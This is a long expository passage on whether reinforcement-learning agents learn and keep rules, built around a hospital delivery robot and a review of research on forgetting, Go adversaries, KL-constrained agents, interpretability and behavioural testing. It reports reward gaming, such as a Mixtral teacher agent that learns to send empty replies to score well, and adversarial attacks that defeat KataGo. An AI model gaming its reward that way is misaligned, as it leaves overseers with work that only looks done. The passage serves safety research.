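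In the last row, about 98% of visits are to the 1,351 states with no more than three unusual features, so the robot has almost no experience with the rest. Each visit also tries only one of the four moves available in a state, so even the best case covers only 19% of state-move combinations. Adding ten more features would reduce the best-case coverage of states from 76% to 0.07%.

These numbers would not matter if the network ignored irrelevant features. If the rule depends on only three of the twenty, there are eight combinations to learn, and training can visit each thousands of times. But the network has to identify those three from data in which other features may vary with them, and goal misgeneralisation arises when it learns to rely on the wrong ones.

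### Obedience removes the evidence

The robot collects training data by acting, so once it learns to avoid the closed area, it stops collecting data there. Suppose all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the penalty for entering is 10. The robot crosses the closed area once, early in training, and then settles on the long route.

After that single crossing, the entry for moving on from the first closed square is −0.5, although its correct value is 8. Suppose this square also has a door to a cupboard, and the entry for going through it is 0 because the robot never tried it. The robot has learned not to enter the closed area, but it hasn't learned how to leave. If someone sets it down on this square and its only moves are onward or into the cupboard, it goes into the cupboard, because 0 is higher than −0.5.

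A table keeps what it has learned about entering the closed area, but a neural network can lose it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) reports this problem in deep Q-networks, which are neural networks trained by Q-learning. Such an agent usually stores its recent experience in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it. If the hospital robot's buffer held the last 100,000 steps, it would cover 12,500 trips. Once the robot had obeyed for longer than that, the buffer would contain no violations. Updates for permitted corridors would still change the shared weights, and nothing would stop the estimate for the closed area from drifting upwards.

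A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the buffer discards the penalty along with the violation. Keeping every experience doesn't either, because violations become a tiny share of the samples.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simple task. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right. She earns more reward the higher she stands, but falls off if she goes too far. Each turn she moves left or right, and the solution is to move right below some point and left above it. A deep Q-network quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it ended up always moving right. On another standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, the network eventually dropped the pole or left the track at a constant rate.

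The remedy uses a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Half of every sample it trains on comes from a permanent store of dangerous states. The algorithm subtracts the predicted danger from the main network's learning target. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Simply showing the main network more catastrophes did not help. In the video game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate as before, so the method doesn't always reduce violations.

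*Trial without Error* (2017) describes similar forgetting in a policy-gradient agent that learned the video game Pong while a shield blocked catastrophic actions. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of attempting such an action still varied between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. Setting the learning rate to zero reduced the attempts, but removing the randomness from the agent's choices did not, which suggests that forgetting caused them.

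An engineer can therefore stop the forgetting by freezing the weights, but the result depends on when they do it. One saved copy might almost never attempt the forbidden action, while a later one might attempt it nearly one time in three, even though both play the game well.

### Agents moved off their usual path

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) tests what happens when a trained agent starts from an unfamiliar state. It divides states into three groups. On-policy states are the ones the agent reaches by following its own policy. Off-policy states are reachable, but the agent's policy doesn't lead to them. Unreachable states are valid in the environment, but no sequence of actions from the normal start leads to them.

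The researchers used Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns reward the first time she crosses each line segment and must avoid five enemies. Their agents were deep Q-networks trained for about 50 million actions. To create off-policy states, they made an agent take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game, or gave it control of a game that a person or another agent had been playing. To create unreachable states, they rebuilt the game so that they could move the player, shift or remove enemies, add a segment, or fill in segments before play began.

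The network overestimated the value of both off-policy and unreachable states in every experiment. In ordinary play, its errors were small and evenly spread around zero. The more the network overestimated, the less reward the agent later collected.

The worst failures came from unreachable states. In one example, filling in a single segment before the game cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. When up to four segments were filled in or the player's starting position was moved, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without crossing any segments. Agents trained with filled segments collected 77% of the normal reward, and agents trained with random starting positions collected 90%, so these states weren't inherently hard.

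More varied experience helped most. Agents that began every training game with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward, both when they took over from a human player and in all the unreachable conditions. Training for longer on the usual games slightly reduced performance in unfamiliar ones.

The study shows that an agent can play well from its usual start and still play badly after a few random moves. A hospital robot would face a similar change whenever someone pushed it aside or switched it on in a different room. The study covers one game and one family of algorithms, and because the game has no penalties, it doesn't measure whether agents break rules.

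### The defeat of superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good place to check whether these failures persist in much stronger agents, because its best programs have played tens of millions of games and far surpass human players. Two players take turns placing black and white stones, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available program, learns by playing against itself. Before each move, it also searches ahead from the current position. Researchers measure this search in visits, and KataGo needs only about 64 per move to outplay any human.

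In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned to build a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it, and then surround KataGo's ring from the outside. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the danger. The attack worked even when KataGo used up to 10 million visits per move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to carry it out by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

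In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, someone writing as a KataGo developer attributes the program's weaknesses with rings to poor state coverage. Rings rarely form when KataGo plays itself, and they have a huge number of variations: large or small, solid or loosely connected, with or without safe space inside. Self-play explores ordinary fights between groups fairly well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over to rings. Any given adversary finds only one or two of the resulting weaknesses.

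*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, so Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries.

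For the second defence, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo's network trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved network. Given enough search, the network usually beat the adversary it had just trained against, but further adversaries beat the final network too:

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
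| 2022, no defence | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

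The adversary was trained separately, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the network it beat. Training the network against one kind of ring did not reliably protect it against another, even though human players see only slight differences between the rings and find them about equally easy to handle.

The gift attack exploits Go's rule against recreating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but the repetition rule makes that capture illegal. KataGo's network trained with this rule in force and receives a marker for moves the rule forbids. The commenter found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the version of the repetition rule changes, and guesses that the network never learned the exception because the version rarely matters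 and the shape is often harmless.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which all the defeated programs used. The new program was just short of superhuman strength and also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

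The defences did make attacks harder. New adversaries needed more training, and some became much less effective when KataGo searched longer. In August 2026, KataGo's main training run moved to transformer networks, and by September it had produced more than 106 million training games, according to KataGo's training page. The page doesn't mention ring attacks, and there seems to be no published test of the new networks against them. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). That result gives some idea of KataGo's strength in ordinary play but is little evidence of how well it resists ring attacks.

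The adversaries found these positions by searching for them. There is no such opponent in a hospital corridor, and random disturbances would expose such weaknesses far less often. But the ring attack is simple enough for a person to repeat once it is known, and tens of millions of games at superhuman strength had not revealed it.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Nobody can list every unfamiliar state, so a designer might try to limit the agent's behaviour in all of them at once. One method is to start with a *base policy* that behaves acceptably and penalise the agent for departing from it. The hospital could record how its porters make deliveries, train a program to imitate them, and use that program as the base policy while reinforcement learning makes the robot faster. The porters never enter the closed area, so the robot should stay out too, even though nobody has stated that rule.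 Staying close to the base policy therefore acts as an implicit constraint.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

If the base policy $\beta$ takes an action with probability $q$, an agent's policy $\pi$ that always takes it diverges from $\beta$ by $\ln(1/q)$ nats. The divergence is 6.9 nats for an action with probability 1 in 1,000, and infinite for an action that the base policy never takes. Any finite limit on the divergence therefore rules out the second action completely, which a finite penalty for breaking a rule can't do.

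Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this protection fails when the base policy only imitates the people the designer trusts. Suppose the porters never enter the closed area, but the imitator has seen a limited number of trips and gives entering a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence of the porters from the imitator is only 0.001, so the imitator has learned well by the usual standard. A robot that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the porters, because the robot sometimes enters the closed area and the porters never do.

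The gap is largest in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which starts with every computer program that could describe the behaviour it imitates. It gives shorter programs more weight, reduces the weight of programs that predict badly, and combines the weighted predictions. Their main theorem shows that once an unprecedented event happens, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator. Over the rest of the agent's life, that policy's total divergence from the imitator is at most the length of the code needed to describe the event and the agent's goal, plus a few smaller terms.

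The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that describes the porters well.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. This needs some extra code, say 20 bits.
3. The imitator gives the second program at least $2^{-20}$ of the first one's weight, or about one part in a million.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the porters changes that ratio.
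5. When the event happens, the agent can follow the second program at a total cost of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats.

The agent incurs most of this penalty when it switches. After that, each reward-seeking action raises the probability that the imitator assigns to the second program, and therefore to further reward-seeking actions.

For the robot, the event could be as simple as the first trip on which every door is open. The bound doesn't depend on how carefully the porters behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, with the complexity of the simplest remaining event growing more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

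The theorem proves that such a policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. The ideal imitator is impossible to build, and the argument matters only where near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The reward was another program's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. The base policy was also unmodified Mixtral. The researchers built the agent so that its divergence from the base policy over a whole conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

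With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent spent much of its budget on the first few empty replies, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used little more of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it sent empty replies only part of the time. In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the same budget had to cover more text. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

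A divergence of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base policy does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers fall persistently silent less often than that, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. No unprecedented event triggered the silence, so the result supports the theorem only in part. As they acknowledge, it shows an agent exploiting a simple pattern that an imitator is unlikely to rule out, but not that the policies with the highest reward are generally simple.

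Their proposed alternative is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps only the most plausible programs and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three programs remain:

| | Enter closed area | Take long route |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Program 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Program 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Cautious imitator | 0 | 0.80 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.80, and with the remaining 0.20 it asks a person what to do. If the true description of the porters is among the programs it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the porters do. It therefore gives probability zero to any action they never take, and the agent cannot take such an action under any finite budget. Cohen and colleagues choose the cut-off so that the true description stays in the set with high probability. An earlier theorem implies that requests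 for help become rare over time.

An imitator could compare the predictions of several programs and ask for help when they disagree, but nobody has yet found a practical way to build one for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models trained together might approximate it, though they are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic. In very unfamiliar situations, the programs might agree on nothing, and the imitator would have to stop and ask at every step.

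### Where extrapolation succeeds

Agents often behave well in states they have never visited. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin still got past obstacles in new levels, and the network in the corridor example was exactly correct behind the pharmacy. KataGo's release notes for an early large-board version say it should play fairly strongly on boards larger than any it trained on. This is the developer's expectation rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every point on the board.

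Extrapolation tends to succeed when the new state follows the same pattern as the old ones and the network has learned that pattern. The corridor behind the pharmacy meets both conditions. Past the ward, the pattern reverses, and nothing in the training data shows this. An engineer with a floor plan can see where the reversal occurs. When the agent uses camera images and has millions of weights, predicting which new states follow the old pattern is much harder, so the engineer cannot assume either success or failure.

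Training can also make some unfamiliar states familiar. Witty and colleagues trained one of their agents on games that began with 50 random actions. When they shifted an enemy's position, this agent performed almost as well as a specially trained one. The hospital's engineers could do something similar in a simulator by starting one trip in fifty inside the closed area. Over 100,000 trips, the robot would practise leaving the area 2,000 times without first breaking the rule to enter it. It would still have no practice with rooms that the engineers forgot to put in the simulator.

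## Reading the reward, the value function and the network

To check whether the hospital robot has learned the rule, an engineer can examine the reward code from training, the value function and the policy network. These three differ in how much they show about what the robot learned.

### Reward code and reward models

A hand-written reward is the easiest to read. A line that subtracts 10 for entering the closed area shows that the designer intended to keep the agent out, but not whether the agent learned to stay out, since the line would be the same if training had stopped after one trip.

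Many agents get their reward from a reward model, which is a network trained on human or machine judgements. This is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. For example, hospital staff could compare pairs of recorded trips, and the network would learn to score trips as they do. Any penalty for the closed area is then somewhere in the reward model's weights, which may be as hard to read as the policy's.

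In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined learned rewards with saliency methods, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. According to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), they used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input, and occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the effect. They checked their findings on inputs they had altered by hand. The learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, as a hospital's reward model would if it penalised red floors. They also found that existing tools often detect changes in the reward that don't matter.

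One example is the earlier penalty of 10, which the robot gets back when it leaves the closed area. A saliency map would highlight the area's boundary, although the penalty and its return don't affect which route is best. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposes rewriting a learned reward as a simpler equivalent one before inspecting it. Here, undoing the shaping changes the short route's rewards from −1, −11, −1 and 19 to −1, −1, −1 and 9, which removes the apparent penalty. In the paper's tests, the rewritten rewards were often much easier to understand.

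An equivalent rewriting can also hide a real penalty. Suppose the robot loses 10 on entering the closed area and never gets it back. The rewards are then −1, −11, −1 and 9, which add up to −4. Adding a potential of 10 on the closed squares turns them into −1, −1, −1 and −1. The total is still −4, and every policy earns what it did before, but no square now carries a penalty. Instead, the robot earns nothing for a delivery made through the closed area. Since the two reward functions are equivalent, it makes little sense to ask which squares "really" carry the penalty. An engineer can still check whether the short route returns less than the long one, because the answer is the same under both.

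Other researchers learn the reward in a readable form from the start, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* warns that this can make the method perform worse.

### What a value of 2 can mean

A value function combines task rewards and penalties for breaking rules into one number, so an engineer can't recover them from a single entry. The long route has a value of 2 for the original robot, which trained without a rule. The value is still 2 after engineers add a penalty of 10 for the closed area, because the long route never enters it. It would also be 2 if each delivery earned 13 and the robot lost 3 for passing a ward at night, since 13 − 8 − 3 = 2. From this entry alone, an engineer can't tell whether training included no penalty, a penalty the robot avoids, or one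 it incurs on every trip.

Comparing neighbouring entries reveals more. In a fully trained table, each action value equals the reward for the move plus the discounted value of the best next move. Rearranging this gives the reward:

$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

An engineer with the table and a floor plan can therefore reconstruct the reward for each move even if the training code is lost. With a penalty of 10 and no discounting, the four values along the short route are −4, −3, 8 and 9, leaving aside moves that turn back. The third column below shows the rewards that these values imply:

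| Step on the short route | True reward | Reconstructed after full training | Reconstructed after one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| 2, into the closed area | −11 | −11 | −5 |
| 3, inside the closed area | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| 4, into the ward | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

The last column comes from the robot that crossed the closed area once, early in training, and then settled on the long route. With a learning rate of 0.5, its four values are −0.5, −5.5, −0.5 and 4.5. The calculation gives a bonus for the first step and the same penalty for moving around inside the closed area as for entering it. This robot takes the long route on every ordinary trip, but its table misstates the penalty because the robot never returned to correct those entries.

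Even an exact figure of −11 shows only that the move is costly, since a sticking door could produce the same number.

A value function may also not match the policy trained alongside it, as happened in CoinRun. A robot trained with PPO chooses its actions using only the policy, so even if its value network assigned a low value to the closed area, the engineer would still have to examine the policy.

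### Why an attribution map needs a test

Researchers also apply saliency maps to policies, often to explain how agents play video games. In the small robot policy described earlier, the red floor lowers the score for the short route by 7.2 and the "closed" sign by 0.8. A map of the camera image would therefore mainly highlight the floor of the closed area. An engineer could not tell from this map whether the robot recognises closed areas or avoids red, because the same pixels show both the closed area and its red floor.

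To decide between the two, the engineer has to change one feature and leave the other unchanged, as in the earlier repainting example, where the robot took the closed route on 96% of trips.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, developed a way to run such counterfactual tests and applied it to three types of saliency map on Atari video games. They also reviewed how researchers had used the maps and found that the explanations drawn from them were often subjective and unfalsifiable. They recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent rather than to explain it. For the hospital robot, the map is useful because it suggests repainting the floor as a test, and the robot's behaviour afterwards provides the evidence.

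Gradient-based maps have another weakness. When the robot takes the closed route on only 2% of trips, a slight change in the redness of the floor shifts that probability about a fourteenth as much as when it chooses each route half the time. The map can therefore be faintest when the robot avoids the route most strongly.

### Features and plans inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activations. One common method is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations recorded in many states to predict a fact, such as whether the corridor ahead is closed. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information. To find out whether the policy uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

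Some agents must contain a good deal of information about their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that accept many different goals, including sequences such as "reach the pharmacy, then the ward". Their algorithm gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices over many such pairs reveal the probabilities of different events. If an event has true probability $P$, the error in the estimate is at most

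$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the longest goal sequence the agent can handle and $\delta$ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

Suppose a more general hospital robot handles sequences of 101 goals perfectly, so $\delta = 0$. If it slips into the closed area on 10% of edge trips, an engineer could recover that probability to within about 4 percentage points. If it slips on 0.1% of trips, the possible error is about 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the probability. Richens and colleagues note that agents don't need to learn such rare transitions. A robot could therefore do its job well without having a usable estimate of how often it risks a rare violation.

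The theorem shows that an agent's model of its environment can be recovered when the agent's goals are given. Inferring the goals requires both the agent's policy and a model of the environment. The theorem doesn't apply to the original hospital robot because that robot has only one task.

Richens and colleagues also cite evidence, including a 2025 study by Bush and others, that agents trained without an explicit model of the environment may still learn one and even plan ahead. If engineers could read such a plan before the robot sets off, they could see whether its next trip crosses the closed area. They would still have to find out whether the robot would make the same plan in other situations.

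### What reinforcement learning changed in a language model

For language models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into a few *features* from a large dictionary. Ideally, a person can name what each feature represents. If researchers train a new autoencoder for each saved copy of a model, feature 12 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 12 in the next.

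Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved this by training one autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints, then freezing it. Their main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which they trained on mathematics problems for 600 steps. It received a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a required marker. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time.

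Most of the change was in about ten features near the model's output. The ones that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. The researchers then added these features to the original model without any reinforcement learning:

| | Original model | With added features | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required marker | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
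| Correct, ignoring the marker | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Used the marker | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues estimate that adding the features recovers about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, although it recovered all of the gain in this test. Most of the gain came from presenting answers in the rewarded format. Training for another 2,000 steps also improved the mathematics, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when the marker was ignored.

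The marker is a simple requirement that the model learned from reward, although the researchers didn't look for prohibitions. They found features connected with the marker and could use them to produce the behaviour, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect a learned rule.

A prohibition would be harder to find with this method. The marker applied to every answer, whereas a rule about closed areas matters only when one comes up. Du and colleagues looked mainly for features whose average activation had changed. If a feature reached a strength of 5 on one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the rest, its average would change by 0.005, while the averages of four prominent features in one training run rose by 0.20 to 0.47. The search would work better on prompts about closed areas, but the inspector would then have to know which rule to look for.

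In one of their own runs, the model's responses to its training problems shrank after heavy training from 205 tokens (words or parts of words) to 9, because it gave only the marked answer. It still wrote solutions of normal length for other problems, so an inspector who tried only those would have missed the change.

The dictionary also did not explain just over half the variation in the model's activations, so a rule could be in the part it missed. Tests that removed features gave clear results for the smallest model but were inconclusive for the models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, removing a set of arithmetic features reduced accuracy on one benchmark from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features barely affected it.

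### Turning a behaviour into a number

An engineer has to decide what would count as finding a rule before searching a network for it. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on explaining agents has lacked such a definition. It counts 105 papers with methods for explaining single actions, 192 for whole policies, and only 3 for an agent's objectives. None of these methods lets a user specify a recurring behaviour and ask why the agent shows it.

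They define a behaviour measure as any function $m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$, where $\Pi$ is the set of policies. It gives each policy a number that is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For the hospital robot, it could be

$$m(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(\text{short} \mid o_i),$$

where $o_1, \dots, o_N$ are camera images from the pharmacy that show a closed short route. A value of 0 means that the robot never takes the route in these images. The engineer can calculate the measure without running the robot, and can also calculate how it responds to a small change in each weight.

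Rachum and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a simulated car on a motorway. At each step, the car earned up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and it lost 1 for a collision. Over the first 4 million training steps, it learned to avoid most collisions by slowing down and staying in the right-hand lane. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties for the extra collisions. To measure this behaviour, the researchers picked six scenes in which a certain action leads to a crash within two steps, and averaged the probability that the policy takes that action.

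They describe how to adapt three existing methods to explain why a measure is high or low, but have not implemented any of the adaptations. One would score each training record by whether its update raised or lowered the measure, which could identify the trips from which the robot learned to avoid the closed area. Another would search for the smallest change to the policy that brings the measure to a chosen level.

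The remaining method uses Shapley values, which divide credit among the features of an observation. It compares the policy's behaviour with different sets of features available, and fills in the missing ones from states that the agent usually visits. In the small robot policy's training, the red floor and the sign always appear together, so either one can be inferred from the other. The average probability of taking the short route is 50% when neither feature is available and 2% when one or both are. The method therefore gives each feature 24 points of the 48-point drop, although the red floor contributes nine times as much as the sign to the robot's score.

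Any behaviour measure also depends on the observations used to compute it. The robot's measure is 0.02 if all the images show red floors and 0.49 if half show the repainted floor. Adding unusual scenes exposes the failure but can create false alarms because, as Rachum and colleagues point out, a policy may choose arbitrary actions in scenes it never reaches. The engineer has to judge which scenes could occur in the hospital.

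### Rules extracted from trained agents

Researchers can try to describe the whole policy in readable rules instead of examining one behaviour at a time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and distinguishes two ways to do this. In 54 of them, the agent learns a policy that is readable from the start, such as a list of rules. In another 34, researchers train a readable surrogate to imitate an opaque policy. A decision tree can serve as the surrogate, and researchers can also use it to prove properties of the policy.

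A surrogate is useful only if it matches the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that many summaries of whole policies come with no formal check of how well they match the agent's decisions or apply in new situations. The paper's method learns logical rules from records of an agent's behaviour, then measures how often those rules agree with what the agent does.

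Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested how much such rules reveal when several agents learn the same task. The tasks were CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, in which it swings up a two-part arm. For each task, Liu used REINFORCE to train eight agents that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the random choices made in training.

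To extract rules, Liu divided each measurement, such as the angle of the pole, into four ranges. This gave 256 possible conditions for CartPole and 4,096 for Acrobot. A rule linked a condition to an action if the agent had taken that action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits. Liu then tested six properties that people might mean by "auditable":

| Property | Question | Result |
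|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Does the log match what the agent did? | Yes, on both tasks |
| Lossless coding | Can the compressed log be restored exactly? | Yes, on both tasks |
| Rule coverage | How many decisions do the eight agents' combined rules cover? | 98.3% on CartPole, 95.7% on Acrobot |
| Behavioural agreement | Do two agents choose the same action in fresh states? | 51.4% of the time on CartPole, not reported for Acrobot |
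| Composition quality | Does a policy built from all eight agents' rules perform well? | Mixed |
| Value-model reliability | Are value functions fitted to the agents' records accurate enough to combine their policies? | No, on both tasks |

Liu's program replayed every recorded step and detected a single altered reward in a copy of one log. Passing this test confirms that nobody changed the log after it was recorded, but not that the original recorder was honest. An auditor could still learn little about the policy from a log that passes, because the test doesn't explain the agent's decisions.

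The main result concerns rule overlap, the number of rules two agents share divided by the number of different rules they have between them. The average over all 28 pairs of CartPole agents was about 0.56, which is the overlap two agents with 100 rules each would have if they shared 72. Liu tested one pair more closely. Their overlap was 0.58, and they had the same rule for all 77 conditions that both sets covered. In 10,000 fresh states, the two agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Always guessing each agent's more common action on its own states would have been right 51.3% of the time.

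The two agents behaved very differently in the same states. In 5,000 states that the second agent usually visits, that agent used both actions about equally, but the first chose the same action in 4,994. In 5,000 states from the first agent's games, the second chose the other action every time. Each agent's nearly constant choice in the other's states resembles the arbitrary behaviour that networks can show in states they didn't visit in training.

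Liu also suspects that four ranges per measurement are too coarse, since two agents can share a rule for a whole range and still differ at most points inside it. Another possible weakness is that the rules summarise the actions each agent sampled throughout training, whereas the agreement test compared the finished policies.

On Acrobot, where the average overlap was only 0.096, a policy that combined the original rules scored −443 on average (the worst possible score is −500). When Liu rebuilt the rules to reflect the action each agent would choose after training, the score rose to −142. On CartPole, the combined policy scored 206 out of 500, compared with 164 for the agent with the best training record, but four of the eight agents scored 500 on their own.

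The study is a single-author preprint on two toy tasks, and the agreement figure comes from one pair of agents, so it doesn't establish how often shared rules fail to predict shared behaviour. But one clear case is enough to show that an auditor can't assume two robots with similar rule lists will act alike.

### When extracted rules constrain training

Liu also used the extracted rules to constrain new agents as they trained. Whenever a rule covered the current state, a mask set the probability of every action except the one the rule prescribed to zero. On CartPole, the average score fell from 327 without masks to 272 with them. Three of the eight seeds did better with masks and five did worse, including all four that had reached 500 without them. When Liu switched the masks off after training, the networks scored only 225. On Acrobot, every agent scored −500 with or without masks, so that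 task provides no evidence of whether masks help.

Part of the problem is that an agent trained with REINFORCE learns nothing from a step in which a mask fixes the chosen action's probability at 1, because no change to the weights can raise that probability. The masks applied to between 37% and 74% of training steps.

The small robot policy shows how this could affect a safety rule. Suppose engineers train it from scratch with a mask that removes the short route whenever part of it is closed. Trips on those floor plans then leave the weights for the red floor and the sign at 0. Trips with the short route open still raise $b$ to 4. The robot never enters a closed area during training, but if the engineers remove the mask afterwards, it enters one on 98% of trips where part of the short route is closed.

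Liu's masks also produced much of the evidence for their own rules. The program updated the rules every 50 games, using data that included actions the masks had forced. On average, forced actions made up 68% of the observations behind the final rules, and the program never withdrew a rule. Liu didn't measure how much of the damage came from this feedback and how much came from the lost learning.

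The masks also raised the share of test decisions that the rules covered from 48% to 76% on average, but agreement between the rules and the network in those states fell from 89% to 68%. Coverage can rise simply because an agent visits fewer kinds of state, so an auditor who tracked only coverage would have seen an apparent improvement in auditability.

These masks enforced the agents' own habits, some learned early in training, so the lower scores don't show that masks for safety limits would reduce scores in the same way.

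### Which obstacles better tools could remove

Some of the obstacles come from the limits of current techniques. Better dictionaries might explain more of a language model's activations, and removal tests might give clearer results in larger models. Researchers could also implement the methods that Rachum and colleagues propose, or repeat Liu's comparison with finer ranges and more pairs of agents.

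The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. A network's weights completely determine its output for every input, so an engineer can inspect the policy without interpreting any weights if there are few enough inputs to test them all. If twenty yes-or-no features describe the robot's situation, a program can run the policy on all 1,048,576 combinations and list every one in which the robot would enter the closed area. But if the input is a greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. No computer could check them all, so the engineer needs either a sample of images or an argument that covers many at once.

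No tool can recover information that never affected training. Suppose one hospital closes a corridor because of an infection and another closes an identical corridor because the floor is wet. Both train their robots in the same simulator with the same penalty and random seed, and get identical weights. When the floor dries, only the second hospital's rule should lapse. An engineer who understood every weight in both robots would still have to ask the hospitals which rule applies to each.

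## Testing behaviour and inferring the rule from it

An engineer who can't find the rule in the robot's weights can still watch what the robot does. The simplest test is to run many trips and count the entries into the closed area. Suppose the robot makes 3,000 independent test trips without entering it. If the true rate of entry were 0.1% per trip, the chance of this result would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. The engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, $n$ trips without an entry give a 95% upper limit on the rate of about $3/n$.

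A rate just below that limit would still produce almost 1,000 entries in a million trips. The robot would need about 3 million trips with no entries to bring the limit down to one in a million. A single entry in the 3,000 trips would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

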